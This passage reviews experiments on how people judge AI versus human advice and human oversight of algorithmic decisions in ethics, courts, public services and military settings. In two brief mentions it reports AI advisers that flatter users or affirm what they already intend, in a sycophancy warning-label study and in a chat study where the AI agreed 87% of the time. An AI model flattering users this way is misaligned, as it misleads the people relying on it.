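The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that reading good advice overcomes much of the aversion, but the question also changed. People who saw only the dilemma said whether they would rather receive advice from a human expert or an AI, while people who read the advice said which piece was more useful to the reader who had asked for it. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to take a personal problem to a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change in question may account for some of the rise.

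The effect of naming the sources is on firmer ground, because the question and the advice stayed the same. Disclosure lowered the AI's share by 6.9 percentage points. Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice, and the reported regression implies these averages:

| Usefulness (1 to 7) | Sources named | Sources hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Ethicist's advice | 5.18 | 4.94 |

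Naming the sources lowered the AI's rating by 0.15 points and raised that of the ethicist, Appiah, by 0.24, so more than half of the effect was a bonus for the human expert rather than a penalty for the machine. The exact split is uncertain, but it suggests that expert framing works for people. Appiah's bonus could come from being human, being an expert or both, and including an anonymous human adviser would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

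Research outside ethics suggests that people trust a source more simply because they believe it is human. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where people judged the reasoning in written comments, average trust was 3.69 when the label said a human had written the comment and 2.93 when it said an AI had. People also trusted comments labeled as human more than comments with no label. When the label named both, average trust was 3.39 with the human listed first and 3.06 with the AI first. The chatbot-first label in the experiments by Reis and colleagues may have had the same effect.

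Disclosure probably has less effect when people already assume they are dealing with a machine. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which opinions of an AI adviser were about the same with or without a plain notice that it was an AI. Explicit warnings that it tended to flatter users did lower people's trust in it, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

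Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider AI advice before learning its source, though they recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. Delaying disclosure would be hard to defend in a hospital, because Jason's parents may care who is advising the surgeon for reasons other than the quality of the advice. The gain from hiding the source was also only about seven points in this experiment.

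### Agreement with the suspected author

For *A moral Turing test*, a study with a co-author at Google DeepMind, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers and justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 230 people read a selection, said whether they agreed, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, with a small payment for every correct guess. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set and 71% for the newer one's.

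The scenarios included everyday choices and moral dilemmas, some of which required the reader to harm somebody directly, such as by pushing a man off a bridge to save five others. For these, people agreed more with the AI's justifications than with the human ones (d = 0.49). For everyday choices, they agreed more with the human ones (d = 0.58). But in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was.

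The evidence that people prefer AI justifications and the evidence that they are biased against suspected AI authors come mainly from different data. In the dilemmas about direct harm, the preference was reliable only for the newer model, and the bias was reliable only for the older one. These results therefore don't clearly show that people like machine reasoning until they suspect where it came from.

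The direction of cause is also unclear, because participants formed their own beliefs about the source. They may have disagreed with a justification because they thought a machine wrote it, or attributed it to a machine because they disagreed with it. Garcia and colleagues shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors, which made them harder to identify. People still agreed less with whatever they took to be AI, but that is compatible with both explanations. The experiment with the newspaper ethicist is better evidence that knowing the source changes people's opinions, because the researchers decided who would know it. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the preference for its justifications is weak evidence of how people would judge current systems.

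### Good advice from a distrusted source

Myers and Everett's participants distrusted AI advisers, while Meincke's considered an AI's advice as useful as a professional's. These findings are compatible because readers can check the quality of the advice in front of them without trusting its source for answers they haven't yet seen.

Meincke's three groups roughly separate trust in the source from the quality of the advice. People who saw only the dilemma could judge only the source, and mostly wanted a human. People who read the advice without knowing its source could judge only its quality, and slightly favoured the AI. Those who had both fell in between. Myers and Everett kept the advice the same for both advisers, so their comparison measures trust in the source and can't show whether better advice would have overcome the distrust.

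It can be rational to admire an answer and still doubt the adviser, because one good answer is weak evidence about the next, particularly if the adviser might fail in unfamiliar ways. A long record of success should be better evidence, but in the separate evaluations of Study 9, a 95% success rate over three years of decisions did not reliably raise HealthComp's permissibility. People may need to see good work for themselves, or they may accept that a machine is competent and still think it has no right to decide. None of the advice experiments measured permissibility, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

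The human adviser used for comparison also matters. Appiah is a distinguished philosopher, and Myers and Everett described their human advisers as trained experts. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead compared an AI with ordinary people. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant. Everyone was told truthfully which kind of adviser they had. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and its advice as better (d = 0.89), although their donations did not differ reliably.

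This is the reverse of Myers and Everett's result, and each person again judged only one adviser, so a machine can gain trust without a side-by-side comparison. The AI gave people more grounds for trust. It wrote an average of 525 words, compared with the human advisers' 64.5, and explained its recommendations much more often. More than a third of the people with a human adviser thought or suspected that it was an AI, but the trust result held among those who believed they were talking to a human.

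Some of the AI's advantage may have come from agreeing with people rather than from expertise. In 87% of conversations it affirmed what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative. If HealthComp mostly confirmed Dr. Jones's first impression, he might trust it for the same reason without making better decisions.

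## How much human involvement people ask for

Onlookers usually learn that a human makes the final decision, but not how carefully that person reviews each case or how often they reject the machine's recommendation. Nominal oversight will reassure people as well as effective oversight does if the mere presence of a human is enough for them, but an organisation has to offer more than formal sign-off if they care about what the human does.

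Experiments on government decisions offer some of the best evidence because several compare degrees of human involvement. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked people how fair they found decisions about predictive policing (forecasting where crime will happen), school admissions and refugee placement. The decisions were made by a human with full discretion, using machine predictions with high or low human involvement, or by a machine alone. People rated machine predictions with high human involvement as the fairest and fully machine-based decisions as the least fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained only part of the differences. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, cite this study as evidence that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer.

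In that experiment, the closely involved human with machine predictions scored above the human alone, so people evidently did not want as little machine involvement as possible. They also seemed to want more than a token human. But a highly involved official both does more of the work and has more say over the result, so the ranking alone can't show whether people value the extra work or the extra say.

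### Final authority and the work behind it

Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) come closer to separating the two in an experiment reported in *Humans versus machines*. They surveyed 3,930 people from a random sample of the German population about decisions by banks, employers, prisons and employment agencies. Each person read one story from each setting and rated how fair it was to make the decision that way, from "not at all fair" to "very fair".

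In the employment agency's story, a computer program holds data on job seekers, and the agency has to decide who gets a support measure such as training. The researchers varied what happened next:

- Mainly human. An employee compares the person's data with those of people who have already benefited from the measure, and then decides.
- Automated recommendation. The program makes the comparison and gives the employee a recommendation. The employee makes the final decision.
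- Fully automated. The program makes the comparison and decides.

On average, people found an automated recommendation about as fair as a mainly human decision, and both fairer than a fully automated one. With an automated recommendation, the program made the comparison but an employee still made the final decision. The results suggest that people care more about who makes the final decision than about how much of the analysis the human does.

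Ratings varied by setting and by respondent. For banks, people rated the automated recommendation as fairer than the mainly human decision. They valued human involvement more in the other three settings, and objected to full automation most strongly in hiring and in early release from prison. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may be warier where the stakes are high, but did not measure how high people thought the stakes were. Stable differences between respondents accounted for roughly half of the variation in ratings that the stories' features did not explain, so some people are much more sceptical of such systems than others.

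As in the nine-country military survey, the story didn't specify how closely the human examines each recommendation. Respondents presumably imagined careful study, and an agency that described its process in the same words would benefit from that assumption whether or not it was true.

### A percentage of the decision

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, described the division of labour between humans and AI in numbers. In December 2019 they asked 2,143 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of systems for processing permit applications. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits, over which officials had little discretion, and the other half considered permits based on need, over which officials had a lot.

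In every system an administrator processed the application, but the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. The researchers varied the other features independently, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance of people choosing a system. The table gives those changes in percentage points:

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
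|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human makes 50% instead of none | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human makes 75% instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| 99% of decisions correct instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal instead of a possible appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |

The baseline for the first three rows is an administrator who processes the application "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", which is close to a definition of nominal oversight. People were only 4 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system when the administrator made three quarters of the decision instead, and the effect for parking permits was smaller. That visa result is the only one of the nine estimates for human involvement that is statistically significant at the 5% level. People's separate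 ratings of each system's fairness changed even less.

Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred to cap human involvement at 25% where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits. This conclusion is shaky because the 4-point gain at 25% is not statistically significant at the usual threshold and could be due to chance.

The small effects may not mean that people are indifferent to human involvement. It is harder to imagine a human making a quarter of a decision than to understand 99% accuracy or a £100 fee. Many respondents were also not reading closely, since only 479 passed all three attention checks. But inattention should shrink every effect, and in the visa task accuracy still had more than four times the effect of the largest human share. The experiment also didn't include a system without any administrator, so it can't show what people would give up to have a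 human there at all.

The same data allow a rough test of why people want a human involved. If they want an administrator mainly to catch the algorithm's mistakes, human involvement should be worth much more when 20% of decisions are wrong than when 1% are. The researchers found no such consistent pattern. Moving from 80% to 99% accuracy changed the value of a 75% human share by −2 points for visas, 0 for ordinary parking permits and +4 for needs-based ones, and none of these changes was statistically reliable.

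This is only weak evidence that people don't think of the human as someone who catches errors. The margin of error for visas is about 4 points either way, as large as the benefit of human involvement. The sample question also described accuracy as the share of *decisions* that were correct, so some people may have assumed the figure included the administrator's corrections.

The effect of human involvement again varied between people. Those who would rather deal with an official than use an app chose visa systems 47% of the time when a human made none of the decision and 54% when a human made three quarters of it. Among people who preferred apps, the human's share made little difference.

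### An overseer for a system that makes mistakes

If people value oversight because it prevents errors, they should care little about having an overseer once they know how many errors remain. Waldman and Martin (2022) provide evidence on this in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, although they designed their study to answer a broader question about what makes public decisions legitimate.

On Mechanical Turk, 294 American workers judged decisions by a computer program and 305 judged the same decisions by humans. Each person read 30 short stories and marked their agreement with "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to 100. The decisions concerned which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, which neighbourhoods the police should patrol, which health services a patient receives and which prisoners get parole. Every story gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. In a parole story,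 for example, the wrong prisoner might remain in prison 30% of the time.

The stories about the program ended in one of three ways. The organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a computer program made it, or did neither. The average ratings were:

| Arrangement | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Program with a human overseer | 8.94 |
| Program with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
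| Human decision | −8.72 |
| Program with neither | −26.39 |

The researchers varied the error rate and the overseer independently, so on average the overseen program made just as many mistakes as the others. People still considered it far more legitimate. The size of this effect is easier to judge beside the effect of accuracy. Averaged over all the stories about the program, legitimacy was 17.74 when 10% of decisions were wrong and −25.61 when half were. An overseer, compared with neither notice nor oversight, was therefore worth

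(8.94 + 26.39) / (17.74 + 25.61) = 35.33 / 43.35 = 0.81

or about four fifths as much as cutting the error rate from 50% to 10%.

That comparison overstates the overseer's value, because the alternative described an organisation that "does not notify citizens or provide oversight", which sounds like an admission of wrongdoing. Notice is a fairer baseline. Compared with notice, the overseer was worth 12.80 points, or about 30% of the same improvement in accuracy, which is still a lot for one sentence about hiring someone.

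An organisation could apparently gain public approval by hiring an overseer who corrects nothing. People had no evidence that this overseer had prevented any mistakes, and some evidence of the opposite, because the error rate could be as high as 50%. Waldman and Martin suggest that a human may reassure people because they assume somebody is checking the results. This assumption may be too generous, since *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2021 review of such policies, argues that laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make matters worse.

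The overseer may not have had relevant expertise. The paper's list of story wordings describes a "privacy professional", but its sample story has only "a professional". If participants read "privacy professional", they gave credit to someone whose training has little to do with whether a prisoner will reoffend. Waldman and Martin call the arrangement a human in the loop, but the wording does not require this person to approve a decision before it takes effect.

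A more charitable reading is possible. The story first reports that a review found, say, 30% of decisions to be wrong, and then that the organisation hires a professional, so some people may have taken the hire as a response to the errors and expected fewer in future. Others may have wanted somebody who could answer for mistakes, which is reasonable even if that person can't prevent them. The first explanation could be ruled out with a story in which the overseer was already at work when the errors occurred.

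Adding an overseer also raised legitimacy most where mistakes do the most harm. Compared with notice, the gain was 19 points for parole, 17 for policing, 13 for health services and 9 for school funding, but only 2 for potholes, which could be chance. Waldman and Martin had instead expected oversight to do less to legitimise important decisions. With an overseer, legitimacy no longer differed reliably by type of decision. If people do credit ineffective oversight, they seem to do so most readily when somebody's freedom or health is at stake.

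The overseen program also scored about 18 points higher than the human decision-makers, but the two are not properly comparable. The human decision-makers had no overseer, and using data about people's online browsing lowered the legitimacy of their decisions by 22.76 points, compared with 8.33 for the program's. If half the stories used browsing data, the program's lead would be about 10 points in the stories that used data collected for the purpose.

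Participants took about ten minutes to read all 30 stories, or roughly 20 seconds each. At that speed, people probably react to the word "oversee" without thinking about what the overseer has achieved. Reading so many similar stories also draws attention to the sentence that changes. But a citizen who skims a government notice may give it no more thought.

### What people credit the human with

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied what people think a human contributes to algorithmic decisions. They used the example of detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had planned. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their own homes and so might receive a warning from such a system.

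Eight of the 21 hosts thought that civil servants could correct the AI's errors. Eight expected officials to be willing to understand the nuances of a case and give the AI information it lacked. Six complained that an AI leaves no room to discuss or argue. Only three mentioned empathy or politeness, and only three wanted to know about the people who had built the system or defined its data. For most of these hosts, human involvement meant someone looking at their case when the decision was made.

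The researchers then ran an experiment in which 223 people each read about one version of the system. In the automated version, the AI evaluated a reported property and the owner received a warning letter based on its output. The other version gave the AI an advisory role and a human a fairly active one. The AI flagged the property, and a civil servant evaluated the output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter.

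Participants rated the decision-maker on three qualities from a standard model of trustworthiness: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). Adding the civil servant improved all three ratings. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. It remained negative, perhaps because the decision-maker was still sending warning letters. Participants also rated the decision process as fairer, by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale.

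In a model with all three qualities, perceived ability and integrity predicted perceived fairness, but benevolence did not. A one-point increase in perceived ability went with a 0.42-point increase in fairness, and a one-point increase in integrity went with a 0.63-point increase. People may therefore want a human involved mainly because they expect a more competent and principled decision, rather than a kinder one. That would fit the interviews, where participants mentioned error correction more often than empathy.

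The data can't establish how much each quality contributes. In separate mediation analyses, the estimated effect of the civil servant on fairness was 1.40 points through ability and 1.23 through integrity. These add up to 2.63, more than twice the total effect of 1.25, so the two routes must overlap heavily. Someone who likes the arrangement probably rates it highly on everything. Earlier research on human managers, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, also found that fairness and trustworthiness influence each other.

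The experiment did not vary anything about the civil servant, such as training, workload or the time spent on each case. The other features the researchers varied were whether the AI followed explicit rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage. Neither had a reliable effect by itself on perceived integrity. The study therefore shows which qualities people attribute to an arrangement that includes a human, but not what the human must do for the arrangement to have those qualities.

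Two previous experiments, one by Yurrita and other colleagues, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between fully automated decisions and decisions with a human supervisor. In one experiment the human supervised every decision the algorithm made, and in the other the human reviewed only cases where the AI was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their civil servant had a larger effect because the AI only flagged properties, leaving the human to evaluate them and make the final decision. If so, people do respond to the human's role, and they see a decision as fairer when a human makes it with a machine's advice than when a human supervises the machine's decision.

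This explanation is plausible and fits the German experiment's emphasis on who makes the final decision. But the experiments also differed in subject and in how they measured people's reactions, and no experiment has compared the two roles under the same conditions. Waldman and Martin's overseer was also a supervisor and raised legitimacy considerably, though their participants could compare many stories.

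In the earlier experiment by Yurrita and other colleagues, a way to appeal did improve perceived fairness. The 2025 paper *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* reviews a similar finding and concludes that merely having human oversight may not be enough. The British permit experiment is consistent with this, since a system lost 9 to 12 percentage points without a right to appeal, at least twice as much as it gained from any human share of the decision. People who ask for human involvement may therefore partly want somebody to argue with after the decision, which a sign-off beforehand doesn't provide.

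People may also want evidence that the decision considered their particular case. Henning and Langenbach tested this with 4,250 Germans, who read about an asylum seeker requesting a transfer, a mother applying for a daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. A human or an automated system made each decision. Some participants learned only the outcome. Others also read either that it followed the "applicable regulations" or what the general criteria were. The remaining groups read reasons specific to the applicant, either the facts that led to the decision or what would have had to be different for another result.

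Giving applicants individual reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, but the effect was larger for automated ones. This narrowed the gap between human and machine, and in some cases effectively closed it, even though no human was involved in the automated decisions. The robot court's flowchart had helped human and machine judges about equally, but these applicants received reasons specific to them. Such reasons from a machine may ease the worry about being treated as a number, which Longoni and colleagues found among patients.

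People can't easily tell whether individual reasons are genuine, and the same is true of a sign-off. Henning and Langenbach wrote the explanations themselves so that they would work for both humans and machines. A real system could produce an equally convincing explanation that had little to do with how it reached its decision.

### Officials whom people distrust

All of these experiments took place in democracies, where people can usually expect some protection from officials who abuse their position. *Power in the Loop* uses China's Health Code to examine what happens when people lack that expectation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, this system combined an algorithm's estimate of each person's risk with intervention by officials, and could send people into quarantine.

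The study asked people to evaluate a quarantine decision when they were confident they posed no risk. The final decision came either from a big-data model alone or from a process that included a human. People were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials had taken part, even after the researchers accounted for their trust in local and central government.

Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were more likely than others to consider the automated system more legitimate than the one with human intervention. Communist Party members tended to favour human involvement. The study's interpretation is that people with connections can hope for flexibility when officials have discretion, while people without connections fear discrimination.

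Such fears had some basis. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes how authorities in Zhengzhou misused health codes in June 2022, which confirmed suspicions that local officials could use the system to suppress dissent. Critics on social media called the code a "good citizen certificate". People who remembered this had good reason to prefer an algorithm that officials couldn't interfere with.

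Authoritarian government may not be the whole explanation, because the people in the study were judging a decision they believed was wrong. A machine that makes a mistake may lack information, but an official who reviews the case and still keeps a healthy person in quarantine has failed to do what human review is supposed to do. Waldman and Martin found something similar in the United States, where each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced the legitimacy of human decisions by 14.84 points and of the program's decisions by 10.80. An experiment in more than one country, with both correct and incorrect quarantine decisions, would help separate distrust of officials from anger at a failed review.

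Similar distrust may help explain why the hybrid judge reassured Black liberals in the United States less than it reassured White and conservative participants. People who don't expect an official to be impartial may see the machine, rather than the official, as the safeguard.

### How often the human overrules the machine

No experiment seems to have told onlookers how often the human overrules the machine, or how many minutes each review takes. Telling them would be the most direct test of how people react to nominal oversight, because it would show whether an official changes decisions or only signs them. The closest evidence comes from the British percentages and the comparison of brief and thorough reviews by a judge, in which even the brief review closed the fairness gap.

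A simple experiment could test this directly. Participants would read about an algorithm that wrongly recommends refusing parole in 10 of every 100 cases. One group would read that the algorithm decides alone, another that an official approves every recommendation, leaving all 10 errors in place, and a third that an official corrects eight of the errors and adds none. If participants accepted the official who approves everything nearly as much as the one who corrects eight errors, and clearly more than the algorithm alone, they would be responding mainly to the human's presence.

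The stories would have to say how often the reviewer overrules the machine and with what results, because approval rates alone don't show how good the oversight is. Review times would also have to suit the decision, since ten minutes may be plenty for a parking permit but far too little for a parole file. Another version could keep the number of errors constant and vary only the review time, to show whether people value the effort itself. Using both separate and joint evaluation would show whether people notice a nominal sign-off when they have no better one to compare it with.

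## How far advice moves the person who decides

The practical effect of an arrangement depends on the influence of the machine's advice, regardless of what onlookers think. This influence is how much more often people choose an option when the machine recommends it than when it recommends the alternative. If 70% of officers order a strike when a machine recommends one, and 40% do so when it recommends holding fire, the influence is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

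The rate at which people follow advice tends to be higher than the advice's influence on their decisions. These officers agree with 70% of the machine's recommendations to strike and 60% of its recommendations to hold fire, which averages to 65% if it recommends each option half the time. But officers who never read the recommendations would still agree with half of them by chance. Doubling the 65% and subtracting 100% removes this chance agreement and gives an influence of 0.30 again.

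To measure how much recommendations influence decisions, researchers have to assign them at random. In a real court, a judge and an algorithm may agree simply because both responded to the same criminal record. Comparison with a group that receives no advice also shows how much each recommendation changed people's choices. If 65% of officers would strike without advice, a recommendation to strike raises that share by only 5 percentage points, while a recommendation to hold fire lowers it by 25.

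### Cadets advised by a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* reports an experiment with 62 American military cadets, who spent three months of a strategic studies course working with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The cadets were randomly assigned either a humanoid robot (41 cadets) or a human (21 cadets) as their assistant.

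At the end of the course, the cadets faced a dilemma about an imaginary war, with five options:

| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Balanced sacrifice | Balanced sacrifice | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. They then read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and chose again. Finally, they read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and chose a third time.

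After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%) changed their answers. Of those who changed, 18 of the 20 with a robot adviser and all 10 with a human one changed again after the opposite recommendation. The median answer in both groups rose from option 2 to option 3, then fell to option 2 with a robot adviser and option 1 with a human one.

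Every cadet received both recommendations, so the share who answered differently under the two is a rough counterpart to the influence measure. Of the 62 cadets, 34 (55%) gave different answers, all moving in the recommended direction. But this share counts a small adjustment, such as a move from option 3 to option 2, the same as a complete reversal from option 5 to option 1.

Of the 30 cadets who changed after the first recommendation, 14 finished on a different option from the one they had started with. The researchers say these cadets "adopted a lasting change", but this doesn't show that the first recommendation had a lasting effect. Only one of all 62 cadets finished closer to minimising total deaths than they had begun, so at least 13 of the 14 must have finished closer to protecting civilians, which is what the latest recommendation favoured.

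### Distrust and influence together

Some cadets in the robot group said they did not trust the robot's morals, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". Nobody questioned the human adviser's capacity for moral reasoning in this way, although one cadet wrote, "He's an idiot." The advice still swayed about half of each group.

One explanation is that a cadet can distrust an adviser and still accept its point. The robot's advice drew attention to the number of deaths, and a cadet could find that number important without giving the robot any moral authority. The cadets' written answers support this. Very few in either group said they were simply doing what the adviser wanted, and most gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives or the duty of soldiers to accept the risks of war.

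The cadets who distrusted the robot may also have been largely different people from those it influenced, since about half of the robot group kept their answers after its first recommendation. One of those who did so cited distrust of the robot's morals. The experiment therefore shows that advice can sway a group in which distrust is common, but it does not rule out that distrust affects how an individual responds.

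The experiment also had too few cadets to support the paper's conclusion that robots can influence moral judgments "as effectively as human advisors". The shares of cadets who changed their minds after the first recommendation differed by only about one percentage point between the robot and human adviser groups, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 25 points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's.

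No group answered again without advice, which is a more basic problem. Some people change their answers when asked a question again, because they have thought more about it or suspect that the researcher wants a different answer. Random changes of mind would not explain why all 34 later changes went the same way, so the advice or the wish to please must have had some effect. The order of the recommendations also matters, because the cadets always received the less popular one first. For most of them, the second recommendation was to move back towards their original answer, which probably took little persuasion.

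The three months of teamwork make the setting more realistic than most experiments, but there was no comparison group of cadets who had just met their adviser, so nobody can tell whether the teamwork increased the adviser's influence. The teamwork apparently left little impression on one cadet in the human group, who could not remember who the adviser was.

### Advice before and after a first choice

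In one experiment in *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), 356 people recruited through a German university made choices in four dilemmas. After each choice, they read advice supporting or opposing it, attributed to either ChatGPT or a previous participant, and then answered again.

People switched 13.1% of the time when the AI advised against their choice and 16.7% of the time when the human did, a difference small enough to be chance. Responses to supportive advice show how often people change their minds when no one argues against them. In the everyday dilemmas, which set altruism against self-interest, the estimated share who changed their minds after supportive advice was about 3% for altruistic choices and 7% for selfish ones. Support may make people more certain, so these figures only approximate the effect of asking again without advice, but they suggest that asking again would not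 by itself have led half of the cadets to change their minds.

The cadets changed their decisions far more often than Wolff's participants did, partly because they had five options and could move by one step. Wolff's participants had only two options, so only a complete reversal counted as a change.

The content of the advice mattered more than its source. The AI's altruistic advice changed the minds of people who had chosen selfishly 24.5% of the time, while its selfish advice changed the minds of those who had chosen altruistically only 10.9% of the time. Wolff suggests that advice works best when it gives people a socially respectable reason to change.

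Another of Wolff's experiments included a group without any advice. The 1,168 participants, mostly students, read nine scenarios, of which eight entered the analysis. The advice came from an AI or a human moral expert, according to its label, and favoured either keeping to a moral rule or getting the best overall result. The statistical model implies these shares for a typical participant and scenario:

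| Advice | Share choosing to keep to the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| AI recommends keeping to the rule | 56% |
| AI recommends the best overall result | 42% |
| Human recommends keeping to the rule | 57% |
| Human recommends the best overall result | 44% |

The AI's influence was 0.56 − 0.42 = 0.14, and the human's was 0.57 − 0.44, or about 0.12 using unrounded figures. Nearly all of the AI's influence came from advice to keep to the rule, and advice to pursue the best result had almost no effect. Without the unadvised group for comparison, the 0.14 would look like a modest push in both directions.

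Participants followed the AI's advice in about 55% of cases, which implies an influence of only about 0.10, slightly below the model's figure. Two of the eight scenarios, such as a choice between a train and a bus, hardly raised a moral question, so the average may not represent harder decisions well.

Many of the cadets moved towards killing more civilians when the adviser recommended minimising total deaths. This doesn't fit a simple rule that people resist advice to sacrifice some people to save more. The cadets' training, their long acquaintance with the adviser and the wider range of options could each explain the difference.

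### Jurors between a judge and an AI

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested what happens when a human expert and a machine give conflicting advice to the person who decides. They drew on Japan's lay judge system, in which members of the public decide verdicts and sentences with professional judges.

Participants read about a murder and rated the sentence they would give from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either to escape his violence or because she was tired of his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house. For half of the participants, an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI trained on a great deal of case law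 recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

The researchers expected people to defer more to the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, which seem to call for human understanding. They found no such effect in either experiment. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison also made no significant difference overall (p = 0.75 and p = 0.10). Mitigating circumstances did lower the average rating, from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

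This design measures relative deference, not total influence. Suppose that a judge's recommendation moves the average rating by J points and the machine's moves it by M, in whichever direction each recommends. If the two effects simply add up, the averages are

judge recommends prison: baseline + J − M

AI recommends prison: baseline − J + M

The difference between them is 2 × (J − M), which is zero if the judge and the AI are equally influential, but also if participants ignore both. A group given no advice, or advice from only one source, would have distinguished these possibilities.

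The experiments are more informative about the gap between J and M. The reported statistics imply that the two sources' pull differed by at most about a quarter of a point on the eight-point scale. A strong preference for the judge is therefore unlikely, at least among the participants analysed. The researchers excluded more than half of each sample for answering at least one question about the case incorrectly, which left 787 of 1,735 participants in the first experiment and 860 of 1,731 in the second.

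In another experiment by Wolff, an AI and a human gave advice at the same time. When the two disagreed, people did not generally favor either one, but they were less inclined to follow the AI if the human adviser shared their gender or seemed similar to them. When the two advisers agreed, people mostly chose what both recommended.

Onlookers in the courtroom experiments generally considered an AI judge less fair than a human one. Watamura's mock jurors, by contrast, made the decision themselves and could treat the AI as one opinion among others. They treated the two recommendations equally, so a court can't count on jurors to discount a recommendation just because it comes from a machine. The mock jurors might still have objected to letting the AI pass sentence.

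### Whether advice needs reasons

If people followed machine advice because its arguments convinced them, advice without arguments should influence them much less. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested this with 1,269 people. Participants were asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice for or against sacrificing one person, with or without an argument. Some learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others saw the same words attributed to a moral adviser.

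The table shows how many people thought pushing the stranger was right:

| Source of advice | Advised for | Advised against | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 0.57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 0.59 |

Adding reasons did not make either source more influential. For ChatGPT, the estimated effect was negative, though chance could explain that. The rough 95% confidence interval runs from -0.25 to 0.03, so a large increase in influence is unlikely.

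Averaged over advice with and without reasons, ChatGPT's influence was about 0.49 and the moral adviser's 0.58. Separate tests of each direction of advice showed no reliable difference between the two sources. When the directions are combined, the gap is at the edge of statistical significance, so people may have discounted ChatGPT's advice slightly, but they clearly didn't ignore it.

These figures are several times larger than Wolff's, and they probably overstate how much advice moves people in general. Krügel and colleagues chose the bridge dilemma because an earlier experiment had found a surprisingly strong influence there. They also analysed only people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, and someone who remembers advice is more likely to have used it. Wolff's advice was also more cautious, phrased as suggestions.

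People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument than when it didn't (3.95 against 3.29, on a scale from 0 to 6), but the argument didn't make the advice more influential. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a dilemma welcome almost any advice as a way out, and afterwards justify having followed it. They point out that people who followed reasoned advice considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than the moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19), but rated the identical advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79).

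That comparison is not conclusive, because the researchers randomly assigned the source of the advice but not who followed it. People with doubts about ChatGPT may have followed its advice only when they found it plausible, which would produce the same pattern without any justification after the fact. People who would have given the recommended answer without the advice also count as followers.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports the opposite result, that people conformed more to an AI when it gave reasons. Its 165 participants in Russia faced 18 dilemmas and received recommendations that, in most cases, went against accepted moral norms. The recommendations came from a human majority of six actors posing as participants on a video call, a simulated AI that gave only its answer, or one that added a sentence or two of justification. Average scores on an index where lower means more conformity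 were 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The effect of adding reasons was large (d = 0.80).

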